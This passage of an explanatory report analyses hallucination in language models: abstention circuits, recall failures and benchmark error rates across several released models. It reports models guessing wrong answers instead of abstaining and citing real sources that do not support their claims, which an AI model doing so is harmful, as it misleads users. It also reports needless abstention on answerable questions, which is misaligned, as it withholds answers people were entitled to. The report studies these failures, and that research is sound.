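A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the sign of the margin matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, averaged over the models and question sets. This is further evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that language models have no usable signal of when to abstain. But the signal was often too weak to change the outcome, and individual models still favoured answering 11% to 41% of the unanswerable questions.

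Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that produce the margin by attaching an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between words, and to each block that processes the result. They first adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them all in another. Most gates followed the pressure. The parts whose gates resisted it make up the "circuit", about 5% of the parts in a typical model.

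The researchers divide the circuit into parts that promote answering and parts that promote abstaining. The parts that promote answering tend to occur in earlier layers, and by the time the others act, the margin in favor of answering has often grown too large to reverse. In this account, a model may contain information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it.

The interventions only partly support those labels. As expected, removing the parts said to promote abstaining made models answer more often. But removing the parts said to promote answering increased answering even more, and it made the models much worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. Those parts seem to help the model recognise when a question has an answer, as well as push it to give one.

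Strengthening the parts that promote abstention up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions on which they abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models became more cautious on both kinds of question, making almost as many new mistakes as they avoided. Even much stronger amplification didn't eliminate false answers.

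A better method was to train a small separate network to read the circuit's activity and decide whether the model should answer. The table shows how often the decision to answer or abstain was right, averaged over the two models in each family.

| Model family | Model's own margin | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 67.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 70.7% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3 | 63.7% | 78.8% |
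| Ministral 3 | 73.4% | 82.2% |
| Phi-4 | 70.8% | 81.3% |

A network of the same kind trained on randomly chosen parts outside the circuit did only about as well as the model's own margin, so the circuit seems to hold unusually useful information. But most of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. If half the test questions were answerable, as the baseline figures suggest, the averages imply that false answers fell much less, from about 30% to about 25% of unanswerable questions.

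Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge. Their experiments support this only for unanswerable questions, since they exclude wrong answers to answerable ones. A model that can detect a missing document may not detect that it never learned someone's birthday. They cite the Nature article for the claim that training and evaluation tend to reward guessing, but they experimented on models that had already been trained. The circuit could therefore have come from binary rewards, from imitation of example answers, or from pretraining.

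### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

The methods described so far mostly reduce errors by having the model withhold answers. Some errors need a different remedy because the model has stored the correct fact but fails to produce it.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of trivia questions. They asked each question six times. If the model never gave the correct answer, they classed the question as one it didn't know. If it was right all six times, they asked again with a changed prompt. The models then got 4% to 24% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt.

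Prompts that began with three wrong answers to other questions had the largest effects, but errors also appeared when the prompt only asked for factual and precise answers. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but under this prompt it named the Arctic fox.

Another prompt said that guessing was better than not answering, because an attempt could earn partial credit. Under this prompt, models made errors on 4% to 14% of the questions whose answers they knew, compared with 4% to 12% under the request for factual answers. The difference is small, but it is weak evidence about the grading explanation, because the models already knew the answers and had no need to guess.

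The researchers then added an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors when the model knew the answer, but at most 3.2% when it didn't, because a better prompt can only help a model retrieve facts it already has.

Some of the milder failures may reflect weak knowledge. A model that gives the right answer 90% of the time has about an even chance of being right six times in a row. The test would then class it as knowing the answer, even though it would still sometimes get it wrong.

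In *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues added a measure of the model's certainty. They tested their classification by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity as it answers. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% when the model had the knowledge, and by less than 8% when it didn't.

Some of the errors on known facts came with high certainty, and these stayed unusually consistent when the researchers changed the prompt, so a consistency check would tend to miss them. They occurred in models with only pretraining as well as in instruction-tuned ones, so post-training rewards can't be the only cause, though they may make such errors more common.

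### Empty shelves and lost keys

Results from these small models don't show how often large ones fail to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by asking about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in several ways.

The model saw the original Wikipedia text up to the point where a fact appears, then had to finish the sentence or answer a question. The fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To count as known, the fact had to be one the model could recall without the surrounding text, answering correctly more than half the time on each of four questions. Two of these reversed the direction of the fact. For example, a model might have to say where the band Oasis played its first gig and also which band played its first gig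 at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, they failed the stricter test on about a quarter to a third of all the facts. When they could reason first, they failed on 11–12%, and most of those failures involved facts they had stored.

The share of facts missing from storage fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 23% in the largest. As the models got larger, poor recall caused a growing share of the errors.

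The results also change how to interpret errors on rare facts. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results without reasoning on facts from the least visited and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Page popularity | Facts stored | Stored facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Least visited fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% |
| Most visited fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% |

The model had stored nearly as many of the less popular facts as the popular ones but was much worse at recalling them. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20.1 points for the less popular facts and 11.3 points for the popular ones. Across the models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they seemed not to have stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find a stored fact, since questions this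 simple don't need several steps of deduction.

The size of the recall problem depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once with a helpful passage, but as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66% of the time. Rewording the questions made no significant difference, so the four tests are not really independent, but reversing a fact often made it harder to recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. The comparisons between popular and less popular facts, and between answering with and without reasoning, are more reliable because they use the same test on both sides.

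The least visited Wikipedia pages are also a poor sample of the rarest facts. Page views measure how many people read an article, not how often its facts appear in training text. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in that text, and other sites may copy or restate it. A model could have stored almost all of Wikipedia and still lack a birthday that appeared once in a local newspaper's obituary.

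### Why recall failures fit neither explanation

Recall failures are part of the knowledge gap because a model that has to answer gets the question wrong. But in the theorem about rare facts, errors come from facts that never appeared in the training text. A model that can finish the Wikipedia sentence has evidently learned something about the fact, so the missing mass does not explain why it fails a direct question. These errors are closer to those that Kalai and colleagues attribute to poor models. Rarity still matters here because models are worse at recalling less popular facts, even when they have stored them.

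Binary grading doesn't explain the failure to recall either. It gives a full point for every fact a model retrieves, so it rewards developers for improving recall. It could explain why a model that can't retrieve the answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. Calderon and colleagues didn't test this, because they asked for concise answers and left the few non-answers out of their calculations.

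Abstaining is also a less satisfactory remedy for these errors. "I don't know" is the best reply a model can give about a birthday it has never seen, unless it can look the date up. But if the model has stored the date, abstaining prevents a false statement while withholding an answer that brief reasoning might have recovered. Rewarding a model for abstaining early could even discourage it from searching its memory.

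A model's knowledge gap depends on how much it reasons before answering. On the same 2,150 facts, the best models had more than twice as many recall failures when they answered immediately as when they reasoned first, although their stored knowledge was the same. To divide an error rate into knowledge gap and attempt rate, researchers therefore need to measure both with the same questions, prompt and amount of reasoning.

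## Error rates of released models and how far they can be divided

Few published tests give a released model the same questions both with and without an instruction to guess. Kalai and colleagues ran such a test when they compared two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which have similar accuracy on SimpleQA but very different error rates.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published results for both models on OpenAI's website, where GPT-5-mini appears as gpt-5-thinking-mini. They tested both again for the Nature paper, this time through a third-party service with its default settings. In another run, they told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and instructed them to make their best guess.

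| Model | Run | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | OpenAI's 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| o4-mini | Nature, ordinary questions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Nature, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI's 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | Nature, ordinary questions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Nature, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

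When told to guess, o4-mini failed to give the correct answer to 79.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini to 78.2%. Their knowledge gaps are therefore almost the same. Dividing each model's ordinary error rate by its gap gives its attempt rate:

o4-mini: 79.8% × 96.2% = 76.8%

GPT-5-mini: 78.2% × 26.6% = 20.8%

If GPT-5-mini had attempted as large a share of the questions it didn't know the answer to as o4-mini did, it would have got about 75% of all the questions wrong. The difference in knowledge between the two models accounts for less than 2 of the 56 percentage points between their error rates.

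GPT-5-mini was also fairly selective about which questions it declined. Assuming it would have given the same answers in both runs, it withheld about 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. It therefore withheld nearly ten wrong answers for every right one, so declining raises its score whenever the penalty for an error is more than about a tenth of the credit for a correct answer. The instruction to guess hardly changed o4-mini's results, because that model was already guessing.

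Whether o4-mini or GPT-5-mini is more accurate depends on the instructions. o4-mini leads by 4.6 points on ordinary questions, but GPT-5-mini leads by 1.6 when both models have to guess. A leaderboard that uses ordinary questions and counts only correct answers therefore ranks o4-mini first, even though GPT-5-mini can answer more of the questions correctly.

None of this explains why GPT-5-mini is more cautious. The paper doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the two models, and different example answers, preference data or rewards could each have caused the difference. The settings may matter too, since GPT-5-mini abstained on 52% of the questions in OpenAI's figures and on 63% in the Nature run.

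Adding two of the larger models from the same study shows how little an error rate reveals about its two factors.

| Model | Knowledge gap | Attempt rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78% | 27% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 97% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 56% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 80% | 96% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 made about the same number of errors. Gemini answered many more questions correctly but attempted nearly all of the rest, whereas Claude declined almost half of the questions it did not answer correctly. GPT-5-mini made the fewest errors of the four models, although its knowledge gap was nearly three times as large as Gemini's.

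### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis tests many more models, but without a run in which they have to guess. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions on business, health, law, software and other subjects. As in the original test by Jackson and colleagues, the main score penalises wrong answers but not abstentions, and the "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly.

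This figure is usually a little lower than the attempt rate, because its denominator includes some questions that the model declined but would have got right. On SimpleQA, the same formula gives 25% for GPT-5-mini, whose attempt rate was 27%, and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose attempt rate was 56%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current list, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but bases this on its net score of 54, the highest on the test. That score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model can raise it by knowing more as well as by guessing less.

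Carbon's published net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1's published accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it answered about 22% incorrectly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon but made nearly five times as many errors.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis list.

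The hallucination rate can also change quickly from one model to its successor. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If Sol's accuracy were 50%, for example, its error rate would be 46% and Astra's about 23%. The lower hallucination rate alone would reduce errors to about 26%, and the higher accuracy alone only to about 42%. Google's hallucination rate fell by a similar amount, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38 points lower than Gemini 3's, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

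Astra is more accurate than Sol and hallucinates less, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would still have chosen Astra. This matters for the grading argument, in which methods that reduce hallucination are at a disadvantage because they lower accuracy. The consistency check did lower accuracy, and GPT-5-mini's caution probably did too, but a new model can improve accuracy and reduce hallucination at the same time.

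When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. Carbon's 54 is a large improvement, and a direct comparison understates it, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that it had also replaced the language model that grades the answers, with little effect on overall scores. Memorising the published questions doesn't seem to explain the improvement either, because scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

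AA-Omniscience now also affects a prominent ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the company's main index on accuracy on this test and 5% on avoiding hallucination. With these weights, a model with Carbon's results raises its expected score by answering another question only if its answer is more than about 58% likely to be correct. Most of the index comes from other tests, including a version of Humanity's Last Exam that has a weight of 10% and gives no credit for abstaining.

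If grading shapes models, hallucination rates should have fallen once such a ranking penalised guessing. Some did, but not steadily. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% in November 2025, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol had 92%, even though OpenAI had already published an argument against rewarding guesses. Astra's drop came afterwards. Developers changed much else in their models during the same year, so the dates alone can't show what effect the ranking had.

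### What web search removes

Web search gives a model facts that it never learned or can't recall. If missing knowledge were the only cause of errors, search should remove most of them whenever the answer is online, and it does remove many. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives gpt-5-thinking a rate of 3.7% on FActScore, a test that checks the individual claims in long answers. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the rate is 1.0%.

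The New York Times commissioned a larger test of search from the AI company Oumi, which entered 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google and checked the AI-written summaries above the search results. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after it switched to Gemini 3. Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that Google's internal figure for Gemini 3's hallucination rate without search is 28%. The two tests may differ in other ways, but together they suggest that search removes well over half of the errors.

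The answers became harder to check as they became more accurate. The linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February, according to The Decoder. Oumi used its own language model for these checks. Google called the study flawed, partly because SimpleQA contains some incorrect answers and its questions differ from what people usually search for.

Search helps less when people ask for detailed answers with sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model playing the user then asked two follow-up questions, and the instructions required citations for factual claims. Outside programming, an automated judge checked the cited sources, including PDFs, and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it.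 For programming, the judge counted the whole response as a hallucination if it contained a single non-existent package or function.

Search lowered the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. The effect varied by subject. Claude's rate on medical guidelines fell from 85.6% to 29.2%, but its rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

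For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. A claim can fail both checks.

| Model | Wrong reference | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, the models rarely got the reference itself wrong. In at least three quarters of Claude's remaining failures, and nearly nine tenths of GPT-5.2's, the source was real but didn't support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions must have answers that don't change over time. Fan and colleagues say part of the problem is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers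 are available mainly as PDFs.

The equation for dividing an error rate doesn't apply to HalluHard's rates outside programming, because they are shares of claims rather than questions, and the number of claims depends on the model's answers. On legal cases, Claude Opus 4.5 cited 734 different references at its low reasoning setting and 1,073 at its high one, while its hallucination rate stayed around 45%. More reasoning therefore gave users more unsupported claims as well as more supported ones. Some unsupported claims may be true, since a model can state a fact correctly but cite the wrong page. The rates also depend on an imperfect judge, which agreed with people 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim.

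### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions, which lets us say more about attempts. Some were about real but obscure things, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others had the same wording but were about artworks and papers that didn't exist.

The models hallucinated more about the obscure items than the invented ones, for which they were more likely to abstain. Missing knowledge can't explain this difference, because a model can't know anything about an invented painting and can't know less about a real one. If the models made more errors about the real ones, they must have attempted a larger share of the questions they couldn't answer.

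Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains a little information about obscure items, which gives the model a small chance of being right and makes guessing worthwhile. This is consistent with binary grading, under which a guess has a higher expected score when the model has partial knowledge. It is equally consistent with the mechanism Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name can suppress the model's default of declining to answer, whether or not guessing is rewarded.

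The pattern didn't hold in Naboulsi's study of smaller open-weight models, where invented citations were more common when no source existed. Asking about a named painting also differs from asking for sources on a subject, because a model may or may not recognise the painting's name, whereas most subjects sound familiar enough for a citation to seem possible.

GPT-5.2 abstained much more often when it reasoned first, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. The models abstained much more on these short questions than in the long conversations, so how often a model attempts trivia questions may be a poor predictor of what it does when someone asks for a full report.

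### Why no single percentage exists

Hallucinations can't be divided into separate shares, such as 60% from rare facts and 40% from grading, because the equation multiplies the knowledge gap by the attempt rate. o4-mini's 77% error rate on SimpleQA would have fallen to zero if the model had either known every answer or declined every question it got wrong.

Dividing the difference between two models' error rates can work better, but only when the models are nearly equal on one of the factors, as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are. Claude Opus 4.5 differs from o4-mini in both factors, and its error rate is about 47 points lower. If we first replace o4-mini's knowledge gap with Claude's, errors fall from 77% to 52%, so knowledge accounts for 25 points and abstention for the other 22. If we replace the attempt rate first, errors fall to 44%, and knowledge accounts for only 14 points. Knowledge therefore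 explains either 53% or 31% of the difference, depending on the order. The data give no reason to prefer either order, so any single figure, including the average of the two, depends on how we choose to calculate it.

How much blame belongs to post-training also depends on the comparison. Three possible baselines for o4-mini give very different answers:

- **Ideal post-training.** The model abstains on everything it would get wrong. Its error rate is zero, so all 77 points count against the post-training it actually received.
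- **Post-training as cautious as GPT-5-mini's.** With that model's attempt rate, o4-mini would get 21% of the questions wrong, so about 56 points were avoidable.
- **A base model that always answers.** With the same knowledge, it would get about 80% wrong. Compared with this model, o4-mini's post-training added no errors and removed about 3 points.

The last comparison is relevant to the claim that post-training raises hallucination, and the other two to the weaker claim that it leaves avoidable errors in place. Both claims are about all of post-training, and grading is only one part of it, so OpenAI's choice of example answers or its preference data could account for some of the 56 points.

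The rates also depend heavily on the questions. According to The Decoder, SimpleQA uses questions that at least one AI model had already failed, so models have a larger knowledge gap on this test than on ordinary questions. Artificial Analysis similarly removed the easy questions from AA-Omniscience, which lowered most scores without any change to the models. gpt-5-thinking had a rate of 3.7% on FActScore without search and 83.8% on HalluHard's medical questions. Both figures are shares of claims in long answers, but HalluHard's questions are harder and its definition is stricter.

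The knowledge gap on such a test can't be used to estimate the singleton rate. The theorem concerns questions that appear as often as they do in the training text, while test designers choose unusual ones. o4-mini's gap of 80% on SimpleQA doesn't mean that 80% of the facts in its training text appeared only once. Many of the tested facts may have appeared several times without the model learning them, and the test leaves out many easy facts that the model knows.

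Released models also differ in size, training text, example answers and reasoning, as well as in any rewards for guessing. In HalluHard, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. Larger models probably know more, but being better at judging when to leave out a doubtful claim would also lower the rate.

We can use released models to estimate how much the error rate would change if one factor changed and the other stayed the same. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's error rate would fall by 56 points if it matched GPT-5-mini's attempt rate, and by 49 points if it matched Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge. Each change is realistic in that another model has already reached that value. But we can't tell from this calculation how difficult either change would be, or whether a developer could make one without affecting the other.

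### Errors that neither explanation covers

Some errors would remain even if a model had seen every fact many times and its training had never rewarded guessing. The equation counts these errors as part of the knowledge gap because the model answers wrongly when it has to answer, but "gap" is a misleading name for them.

The recall failures in the tests on Wikipedia facts are one example, and misread sources are another. When Oumi asked Google which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, the AI summary drew on the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. For another question, it found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. The correct answer was on the page in both cases, so the errors can't be explained by how rarely the facts appear in the training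 text. Binary grading gives no credit for such errors either, and a system that doesn't detect its mistake has no reason to abstain.

Sources can also be wrong. Sims reports that Google's AI repeated false information from a BBC journalist's blog post the day after it was published. Asked when the Bob Marley Museum opened, Google gave 1987 instead of 1986, drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Falsehoods in training text have a similar effect. The theorem assumes there are none, and Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when there are some. A model that has read the same false statement many times may repeat it with high confidence, so giving credit for abstention would do little to prevent the error.

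In long conversations, models sometimes repeat their earlier mistakes, because each new answer depends on the whole conversation so far. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. In programming, however, hallucination became less common in later turns, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing a single function.

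Finally, some apparent errors come from wrong answers in the test's answer key. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking on SimpleQA with web search, and an estimate that about 3% of the test's answers are wrong. More than half of the errors that remain with search may therefore be mistakes in the key.
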